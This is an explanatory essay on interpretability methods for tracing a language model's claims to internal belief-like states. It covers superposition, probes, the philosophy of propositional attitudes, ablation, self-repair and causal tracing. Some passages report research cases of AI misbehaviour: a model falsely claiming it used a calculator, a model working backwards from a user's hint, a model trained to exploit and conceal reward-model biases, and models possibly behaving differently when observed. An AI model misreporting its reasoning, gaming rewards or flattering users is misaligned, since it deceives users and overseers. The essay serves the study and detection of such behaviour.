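# Matching a language model's claims to the internal beliefs they depend on

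## From a generated claim to the internal state behind it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one piece at a time, and many of the sentences it produces are claims, meaning statements that can be true or false. The model produces each claim through a long numerical computation, which anyone who runs the model can record. Matching a claim to an internal belief means finding the state in that record that the claim depends on. For example, a model might use a state that represents Dallas as a city in Texas to produce the word "Austin". "Belief" here means only a state that represents something as true and that the model uses as true. This definition doesn't require the model to have a mind.

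### How a model produces a sentence

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at every token position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, so that in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the position of "is" can receive what earlier layers computed at "Dallas". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of artificial neurons, then transforms the information at its own position. According to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, MLPs are often where a model retrieves facts. Both parts add their output to the vector and overwrite nothing:

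vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier parts of the model have added at that position, so a researcher can examine what each part contributed.

Even a small model's internal state contains many numbers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) uses Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model, as its test case. The model has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, so a ten-token prompt produces about 870,000 numbers in the residual stream alone. Attention adds more. For Llama 3 70B, a larger model from Meta, *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) counts 64,000 separate attention links feeding a single prediction after 100 earlier tokens, with each link carrying 128 numbers.

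All these numbers are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. The weights are set during training, and the model applies the same weights to every token. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) draws a parallel distinction between standing attitudes, which a network would hold in its weights, and attitudes active at a given moment, which would show up in its activations. For example, the weights may encode the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas even while the model is answering questions about cooking. Matching a claim to a belief concerns the occasion when that fact becomes active and contributes to an answer.

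After the final layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 92 per cent.

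### Features and shared neurons

Usually no single neuron stands for Texas. Researchers who studied neurons one by one found that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Much of the field has therefore moved from neurons to features, which it usually treats as directions, meaning particular patterns across all the numbers in a vector. To measure how strongly the "Texas" feature is present, a researcher projects the activation onto the Texas direction. On this view, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the features active at that moment. Barez and colleagues regard this view as useful but only approximate, because some concepts have turned out to have curved or otherwise nonlinear representations.

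The leading explanation for why features share neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, 2,560 numbers could hold only 2,560 features, but they can hold far more if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random in a space of that size typically have an overlap of about 0.02, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. This overlap causes interference, so a reading of "Texas" picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

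Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many features this lets a layer store. Suppose that a layer stores *m* features, that at most *k* of them are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and that a simple projection should recover each strength to within an error ε. If the overlap between any two feature directions is smaller than ε/*k*, the total interference from the active features stays below ε. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and that not many fewer will do. Squaring the number of stored features therefore doubles the number of dimensions needed, while doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many.

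The theorem shows that there is room for superposition, but not that trained models use it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in actual language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to represent several concepts even where features don't outnumber them. Either way, when a model produces "Austin", features for Texas, capitals, cities, the question format and the tone of the conversation may all be active in the same neurons, so the presence of any one of them is poor evidence that the model used it to produce the answer.

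### Three steps from claim to state

Asking the model why it wrote "Austin" doesn't settle which internal state was behind the answer. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, the model predicts its explanation in the same way as any other answer and doesn't read it off a log of its internal steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku being asked for the cosine of 23,423 and writing that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside it, though their method could have missed one.

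Finding the internal state behind a claim requires isolating the claim, identifying the propositions inside the model that it could depend on, and then showing that it depends on one of them.

**Isolating the claim.** *D-Score* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements, points out that a claim and a sentence are different units. "Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas" also implies that Dallas lies in a state and that Austin is a capital. To isolate one claim, one has to find the decisive token, where the output commits to that claim over its rivals. If somebody has just asked for that capital, the decisive token is "Austin", chosen over alternatives such as "Houston", and the rest of the sentence repeats the question. If the model had written the same sentence unasked, "Austin" would have committed it to very little. The decisive token would then be "Dallas", since replacing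 it with "Houston" would keep the sentence true but replacing it with "Oakland" would make it false. Experimenters usually avoid this ambiguity by reversing the sentence, so that the prompt ends in "is" and the next token carries the whole claim. They need this precision because most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one specific token, as Barez and colleagues note.

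The next step is to list the propositions (complete contents that can be true or false) that the model represents at the time and that could lead to the decisive token, such as "Dallas is in Texas" or "The user thinks the answer is Austin." A list of active concepts such as "Texas" and "capital" isn't enough, because the same concepts occur in many propositions, some of them false.

**Showing dependence.** A model can represent a proposition without using it. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about a certain word while writing an unrelated sentence. The word appeared in the activations but faded to baseline by the final layer, with effectively no influence on the text. Zahedi and colleagues found something similar in Gemma's answer about Dallas. They could decode "Texas" from the vectors at two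 positions, that of "Dallas" and the one where the answer appears. When they replaced the Texas component of the layer 21 vector at "Dallas" with one for California, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", with 89 per cent probability. In their wider set of such questions, edits at the answer position showed that the model was not using the state or country there, even though it could be decoded correctly.

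### What could lie behind "Austin"

At least four explanations could account for a model answering "Austin". They differ in what the answer depends on, and therefore in which changes would alter it.

| Explanation | What "Austin" rests on | A change that would help tell |
|---|---|---|
| Two stored facts combined | "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" | Put California in place of Texas inside the model: the answer should become "Sacramento" |
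| A memorised association | A direct link from "capital" and "Dallas" to "Austin" | Make the same replacement: "Austin" should survive |
| Something the user wrote | An earlier mention of Austin, taken as information | Remove the mention: the support for "Austin" should go with it |
| A wish to please the user | A representation of the answer the user hopes for | Keep the information but let the user hope for "Houston": the answer should follow the hope |

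Memorised association is a serious alternative explanation because many words often appear together in training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) warns that when the subject of a question often occurs near its answer, a model can answer correctly without combining the two facts. Both explanations can also be true at once. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut alongside it. In such cases, a good match must include how much each route contributed.

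The two explanations that involve the user are harder to distinguish. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions, some preceded by a right or wrong answer that the prompt attributed to the user or to a document. On average, models that were wrong on their own adopted a correct suggestion in 78 to 90 per cent of cases, while models that were right on their own kept their answer against a wrong suggestion in only 31 to 41 per cent. An assertion in the prompt could therefore explain many of a model's claims, including true ones. The experiment provides less evidence about whether models are trying to please the user. Models gave documents more weight than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, the reverse of what one would expect if they deferred mainly to please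 the user. But the difference was modest on average, and such behaviour could reflect a mixture of motives.

Looking inside the model doesn't automatically resolve this either. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same cosine it could not compute, this time as one step in a longer problem, and included a user's remark that the final answer had come out as 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from the hint and gave 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the internal features for "4" or for division by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8, which is good evidence that the claim depended on what the user wrote. The researchers could not see why the model attended to the hint at all, and could only conjecture that it had a tendency to flatter.

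### Why anyone wants a match

The most obvious use is telling a lie from an error. Suppose the model says that Houston is the capital of Texas. If it represents Houston as the capital, or has no relevant information, it is simply wrong. But it may represent Austin as the capital while something else drives the output. *D-Score* similarly separates unsupported claims that conflict with information inside the model from those the model has no information to doubt. Giving the model better facts will help only if it lacks the correct information. Chalmers adds that safety and ethics depend on telling beliefs from goals. If a system represents members of some group as often being denied loans, that may be an accurate belief about the world or a goal the system is pursuing.

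Matching an output to an internal state can also help trace a fault to its source. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's activations into sentences and found repeated suggestions that the user's first language was really Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. The fault here was the choice of language rather than a false statement, but a false statement could also be traced to training data in this way.

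Finally, auditors want to know whether a model acts on the reasons it gives. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program scoring its answers, and to conceal this. When asked for a poem, the model often added a rhyme about writing the poem, which the scoring program supposedly rewarded. When Lindsey's team suppressed the features associated with those biases, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48 to 12 per cent.

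### The methods on offer

None of the main methods isolates the claim, so a researcher usually does that beforehand. The methods differ in which of the other two steps they are meant to perform.

- A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large fixed dictionary of features, supplies raw material for naming candidates, though its entries are concepts and not whole propositions.
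- An attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered the logit of a chosen token on one prompt, is meant to supply dependence.
- A probe, a simple classifier that researchers can train on pairs of inputs affirming and denying the same statement, tests whether the model represents a candidate as true; it needs the candidate in advance and, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, observe of probes in general, finding information doesn't explain how the model uses it.
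- A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences, is meant to supply candidates in the form of complete propositions, without a list drawn up beforehand.

Experimenters can also test directly whether the claim depends on a candidate state, however the candidate was found. They remove the state during a run, replace it with one from another run, or add to it, and then measure how the probability of "Austin" changes.

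## What counts as a proposition inside a model

When we say that a model's answer "Austin" depended on "Dallas is in Texas", we assume that a pattern of numbers inside the model represents a complete proposition. The numbers are unlabelled, so we have to justify reading them as that proposition rather than as a loose concept or a similar proposition that would have led to the same word. Philosophers worked on this problem for people long before language models existed, and much of the current discussion adapts their answers.

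### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. A concept, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "large", is neither true nor false. On one standard view, a proposition is a structure of concepts, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is large". An attitude is the stance a system takes towards a proposition. Belief and desire are familiar examples. Others are credence, or degree of belief (a credence of 0.25 in rain means treating the chance of rain as one in four), and supposition, taking something as given for the sake of reasoning.

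A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so knowing the concepts isn't enough to identify the proposition. We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. A system that represents "Australians are unsuccessful", another of Chalmers's examples, might believe it, want it to be true, give it some probability or merely suppose it, with very different results. In the Dallas case, the model has to be treating "Dallas is in Texas" as true, and not as something the user has asked it to check.

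A network would hold standing beliefs in its weights. These beliefs can affect a claim only through the activations they help to produce, so a match always links the claim to an active state, even if correcting the claim permanently would mean changing the weights.

### The objection that models have no beliefs

Chalmers defines generalized propositional attitudes, which play the role of beliefs and goals in explaining behaviour but don't require a mind. This is his reply to the objection that beliefs are mental states and models have no minds, so there is nothing to match a claim to. Even a thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. So does a mouse with a map-like representation of its surroundings, although nothing in the map is arranged like a sentence.

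Other sceptics argue that because a model is trained to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake the "redescription fallacy" and add that developers later train chatbots for other things, such as helpfulness and honesty.

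Models also give different answers when a question is reworded, which seems unlike how beliefs behave. Chalmers accepts that in such cases a model may have no stable belief and may only make different judgements on different occasions. This instability matters less for matching a claim to an internal belief, because each match concerns a single occasion.

The reply from generalized attitudes succeeds, but if even a thermostat has such attitudes, we learn very little from being told that a language model has them. Any more informative claim has to rest on evidence for particular contents. The reply also leaves open whether language models have beliefs in the richer, ordinary sense. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that their behaviour is stable enough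 for beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

### Thought logging

Chalmers's long-term goal is what he calls thought logging, in which a separate system would take in the computational facts about an AI system, including its weights and activations, and output a running list of the AI system's attitudes. His sample log for a chess player has four lines: the goal of winning, a judgement (credence 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 would win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

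A list like this doesn't show which entries led to which. Chalmers therefore suggests an extension, reason logging, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming it. A match is much like one of these links, except that it leads to a claim instead of a later attitude.

No log could be complete, because each belief brings with it an unlimited number of others. Anyone who believes that Dallas is in Texas is also disposed to accept "Dallas is in Texas or the moon is made of cheese", and any other sentence could follow the "or". Chalmers proposes logging only active attitudes, logging only the most significant ones, or searching for attitudes that meet a chosen criterion.

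Restricting the log to active attitudes is the natural choice for matching, and it also shows a difference that a list of standing beliefs would miss. One network might store "*p* or *q*" and look it up, while another stores only *p* and infers "*p* or *q*" when asked. Both are disposed to accept "*p* or *q*". But if a researcher erased *p*, the first network would still give the same answer, while the second would lose its basis for it.

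### Information and use

Most theories of what makes an activation represent one thing and not another rely on one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with. For example, a neuron that fires at edges of a certain orientation represents such edges. Probes test for this kind of correlation. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. Researchers can test for use by intervening on activations. If amplifying a unit makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats.

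Each principle gives wrong answers if applied alone. Millière and Buckner describe the standard problem with using only information. Flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. This theory leaves no room for false beliefs, so we can't use it to distinguish a model that is wrong from one that is lying.

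Goldstein and Levinstein raise a different worry, about a network trained on the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no picture of the board. Probes could still read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have recorded only the moves so far, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello in its own training and computed the board from those moves. In that case, "this square is black" would have been a proposition in the probe and not in the network. As evidence against this, the experimenters edited the activations for a square and found that the network's moves changed to suit the edited board.

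Chalmers discusses a case in which use alone is an unreliable test of belief. Researchers found a middle layer of the language model GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained that layer to favour "Rome". The edited model then advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, so by the use principle it had acquired a new belief. Yet when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "The Eiffel Tower". Because the edit affected answers about the tower but not this answer about Rome, it is unclear whether the model gained a belief or only a habit of completing certain phrases.

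Many theories deal with the frog example by adding function, so that a state represents what it is *supposed* to respond to, given the history that selected it. For a model, that history is its training. Millière and Buckner show how this makes errors testable, using grammar as their example. A model might write a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe on the activations classifies the subject as plural, and editing the activations to change only that classification to singular corrects the verb, there is good though not conclusive evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The same procedure could in principle explain a false claim about a capital city, provided that training had given the state the function of tracking cities and not just words about cities. Philosophers disagree about whether next-token prediction alone can give a state that function. In other work,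 Millière and a co-author argue that later training on human preferences can, because it rewards factual accuracy.

### Standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that lets a model tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to determine what it writes. They set four standards for what counts as one, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

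**Accuracy.** The tags should be mostly right on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. Otherwise, true beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs so well, and there would be little point in speaking of beliefs. But the test questions have to be about settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that other researchers trained to recognise true statements. The probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent accurate once the set included sentences with "not".

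A model's truth tags should be coherent. If it tags "Dallas is in Texas" as true, it should tag "Dallas is not in Texas" as false, tag paraphrases the same way, and tag combinations with "and" and "or" consistently. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model shouldn't tag both "even" and "odd" as true. This standard is weak on its own, because tags that tracked what is true in a certain imaginary world would also meet it.

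**Uniformity.** One decoding method should work for cities, numbers and any other subject. A researcher could then use it where nobody knows the answer in advance. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a practical requirement, since a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that would be very hard to read. They also mention weak evidence that current models fall short. In one study, the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positively and negatively phrased statements.

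**Use** requires the model to rely on the tags as one relies on beliefs. Suppose it recommends an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it starts recommending a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. The test is hard to interpret because how a belief affects the output depends on the system's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but write different things.

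Accuracy, coherence and uniformity are properties of a whole system of tags, measured over many sentences. A model could do well on all three, tag "Dallas is in Texas" as true, and still produce "Austin" from a memorised association. Use is the only one of the four standards that bears on whether this claim depended on this proposition, and only if the researcher tests it on the occasion when the model makes the claim.

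### Whether the evidence can single out one proposition

A long tradition in philosophy holds that even complete evidence may leave a person's beliefs undetermined. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and with enough adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary, either translation could fit everything the speakers do. In 1973 Donald Davidson extended the problem from translation to beliefs and desires, in a programme he called radical interpretation. His interpreter sees only behaviour and has to begin by assuming that the person's beliefs are largely true. In 1974 David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, from which to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Researchers who can record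 every activation in a model are in nearly the same position as Lewis's interpreter.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, turns this tradition against thought logging. Its argument can be set out as follows:

1. What fixes a system's attitudes is the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of its behaviour and internal organisation.
2. Several incompatible interpretations can do this equally well.
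3. So there may be no unique set of attitudes for the system to have.
4. Thought logging aims to recover one determinate sequence of attitudes.
5. So what a log contains will depend on choices the interpreter has already made.

The abstract concludes that one must either reject the theory in the opening premise or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

This problem matters for matching because different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same claim. A model that says Houston is the capital of Texas, for example, could equally well be lying or mistaken. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking again when the model would gain nothing from misleading the user, or by looking for an active state that represents Austin as the capital. The argument requires competing interpretations that fit *all* such evidence, and the abstract gives no example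 of such a pair for a language model.

Defenders of thought logging can also deny the opening premise. If content depends on what a state correlates with and what training selected it to do, then an interpretation can make perfect rational sense of a model and still be wrong. This reply depends on a theory of content, and no complete theory exists. They can instead accept the premise and add constraints. Lewis proposed attributing to Karl even the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training, which rules out many strange interpretations. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more radical possibility, that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts of mind apply to language models.

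Some indeterminacy would be harmless. If two interpretations predict the same outputs in every situation and after every edit to the model's activations, someone trying to correct a false claim can use either one. The indeterminacy would be serious if the interpretations differed on whether the model was lying.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because the usual behavioural methods don't work on language models. Economists can learn how likely a person thinks something is by offering bets, but a language model can't receive a payout. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside isn't enough either. Researchers usually list the features of belief, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief, but other states can have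 the same features.

Their main example is acceptance, a notion from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a proposition is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence during a trial. Acceptances guide what a system does, occur across many subjects and have to be fairly consistent with one another, so they could largely meet the standards for belief. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences provides no data on how the state it detects responds to changes in evidence or stakes.

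Friedman and Duede compare research on language models to research on weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Early experimenters applied signals to the whole fish. Researchers realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce localised ones. When they tried localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. The lesson for language models is to start from behaviour in varied settings and to use tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one study that Friedman and Duede cite, models gave their views on issues such as single-use plastics and made related choices, such as which utensils to use. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after they read documents or debated the issue. A belief-like state found in a fresh conversation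 may therefore be a poor guide to what a claim made late in a long one depends on.

The argument is convincing as a criticism of probing in a single setting, but it doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough to identify a model's beliefs. Friedman and Duede raise the possibility that models act differently when they detect that someone is observing them. Behaviour in ordinary use also can't distinguish between explanations that lead to the same word, such as combining two facts and recalling a memorised association. Researchers could vary the stakes while recording activations, though Friedman and Duede say that designing a dataset for this would be a research task in itself.

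### Fiction, supposition and grain

Fiction is a hard case because a model can use a proposition consistently without taking it to be true. Suppose a user asks for a story in which Houston is the capital of Texas, and the model writes "They reached the capital, Houston, at dusk." Some internal state has to link Houston with being the capital, and it guides the text much as a belief would. Coherence doesn't distinguish this state from a belief, since a story can be perfectly consistent. The state might be a true belief about the story ("in this story, Houston is the capital") or an acceptance that lasts only as long as the story does. The natural test is to interrupt the story and ask for the real capital. If the model answers "Austin", and it internally tagged "Houston is the capital of Texas" as false throughout, then it never took the fictional claim to be true. Role play can be harder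 to test, because a model may answer the interruption in character.

A careless test of use can mistake a supposition for a belief. A model can assert "If Houston were the capital of Texas, the governor would work in Houston" while representing the "if" part as false. The claim is the whole conditional, and the belief it rests on is more like "governors work in the state capital". But if a researcher replaced Houston with El Paso in the state that carries the supposition, the end of the sentence would probably change as well, and the claim would seem to depend on a belief that Houston is the capital. Chalmers avoids this mistake in his chess log, which gives a credence of 0.8 to the conditional "if I make this move, I will win" and records no belief that the move will happen.

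The problem of grain arises when two propositions that differ in detail predict the same output. "Dallas is in Texas" and "Dallas is in the state whose capital is Austin" both lead to "Austin", but only the first also helps to answer what the largest city in that state is. If swapping Texas for California inside the model changes its answers for both the capital and the largest city, the internal state probably represents "Dallas is in Texas". If only the capital changes, the narrower proposition fits better.

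Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide propositions. If propositions are structures of concepts, the two about Dallas are clearly different. Some philosophers instead identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On that view, "2 + 2 = 4" and "seven is larger than two" are the same proposition, because both are true in every world. That is too coarse for a model that might get one right and the other wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard falls between these views. It requires the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which describe the same situation in different words.

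Models may not all divide content into concepts in the same way. Chalmers reports that the method behind the Eiffel Tower edit handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately, which may mean that it had found words rather than concepts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found the same core features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If no available test can distinguish two candidate propositions, a researcher should report both, or only the content they share.

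## What it means for a claim to depend on an internal state

To show that "Austin" depends on a particular state, a researcher changes that state, holds the rest of the computation fixed and sees whether the claim changes. David Lewis gave this idea its standard form in 1973: one event depends on another if it happens when the other does and wouldn't have happened without it. Mueller (2024) observes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research mostly takes this theory for granted. The theory suits neural networks unusually well because anyone who has a model's weights can rerun a prompt with one activation changed, whereas nobody can rerun history with one event missing.

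### Measuring the change

Watching only the word the model writes is a coarse test, because a change can take away much of the support for "Austin" without dislodging it. Researchers therefore often measure the logit margin, which is the logit of the decisive token minus the logit of a chosen rival:

margin = logit("Austin") − logit("Houston")

At a margin of 3, "Austin" is about 20 times as likely as "Houston", and at 0 they tie. The effect of changing a state is the drop in the margin:

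effect = margin in the original run − margin in the changed run

If the effect is larger than the original margin, "Houston" overtakes "Austin", although some third city could still beat both.

Ablation removes a state. The simplest version sets it to zero, but Mueller notes that researchers generally consider this unprincipled unless zero is the state's normal default. Researchers can instead replace the state with its average value over many other texts, or with its value on one unrelated text (resampling). In patching, which is more specific, the researcher runs a second prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Oakland is", saves one activation and copies it into the run about Dallas. The effect shows how much the margin depends on whatever differs between the two prompts at that activation.

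Both methods need a new run for every state tested, which is slow for a model with millions of connections. A gradient estimate is a shortcut. The gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when the state changes very slightly, so

estimated effect = (original value − new value) × gradient

For ablation to zero, this is the original value times the gradient. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, give estimates for all connections. But the estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly, and adding up estimates can hide effects. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, note that a connection may raise the margin at one token position and lower it at another, so that its total is near zero. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, allowing such cancellation changed about 17 per cent of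 the top 1 per cent of connections, whereas rankings from different parts of the data differed by only about 4 per cent.

### When removing one state changes nothing

Suppose two states, *a* and *b*, each equal 1 when active and 0 when removed. In one imaginary model, the margin is 3*a* + 2*b* − 1. In another, it is 4 max(*a*, *b*) − 1, where max(*a*, *b*) is the larger of the two values.

| Removed | Margin if 3*a* + 2*b* − 1 | Margin if 4 max(*a*, *b*) − 1 |
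|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| *a* | 1 | 3 |
| *b* | 2 | 3 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

In the additive model, the answer is still "Austin" when either state is removed, so someone who looked only at the word would conclude that neither state mattered. The margin shows that both do, because it falls by 3 without *a* and by 2 without *b*. In the max model, removing either state alone leaves even the margin unchanged, although removing both changes the answer. Single ablations therefore miss the effect of both states. Gradients don't solve this problem. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.99, the gradient estimate of the drop in the margin from removing *a* is 4, but the true drop is 0.04.

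An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are present and each would be enough on its own. Mueller borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. In both imaginary models, the word "Austin" is overdetermined because either state alone keeps it ahead. In the max model, the size of the margin is overdetermined too.

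Backup, which philosophers call preemption, differs from overdetermination. Suppose that in the max model *b* is 0 while *a* is active, and rises to 1 only if someone removes *a*. The margin is 3 before and after the removal, but in the original run the answer rested on *a* alone. The result changes if "holding the rest fixed" means keeping *b* at its original value when *a* is removed. The margin then drops to −1 under backup, where that value is 0, but stays at 3 under overdetermination, where it is 1.

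One way to detect overdetermination is to switch states on as well as off, as Mueller recommends. If both states start at 0, activating either one raises the margin from −1 to 3, so the test identifies both. But switching on one state at a time would miss states that the model needs together. If the margin were 4 min(*a*, *b*) − 1, activating one state would do nothing, although removing either when both were active would flip the answer. The other option is to remove states in combination, but the number of subsets doubles with each added state, so 12 states have 4,096 subsets and 40 have over a trillion.

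Dependence also isn't always transitive. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a claim may depend on a late state, and that state on an earlier one, without the claim depending on the earlier one. Matching "Austin" to an early state therefore requires testing whether the answer itself depends on that state, unless all of the state's effect on the answer passes through a single bottleneck.

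### Self-repair in language models

Trained models often compensate for ablations. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. A head's direct effect is what it adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

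One experiment resampled attention heads one at a time in several models, using a million tokens of general text for models such as Pythia-1B. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the missing head (self-repair), but the compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted better without the head.

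Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before computing logits, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, including other support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to this effect.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes another mechanism in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three heads copy the right name to the output, while two others normally push against copying. When the experimenters removed the three copying heads, the other two pushed less, which accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. Other heads that did little in the normal run began to support the right name only after the removal, which is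 backup in the strict sense.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a claim doesn't depend on a state. It is less clear how often models contain exact redundancy of the max kind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller (2024) also considers redundancy common, but wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller also wrote that the effects of causes in neural networks usually add up. If so, measuring the margin will reveal most of these causes.

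### Causal tracing and fact editing

The best-known early attempt to find the states behind a factual claim is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. It uses three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
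2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one clean activation back.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. This test restores a state instead of removing it, so it can find a state that single ablations would miss because another state has the same effect.

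Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

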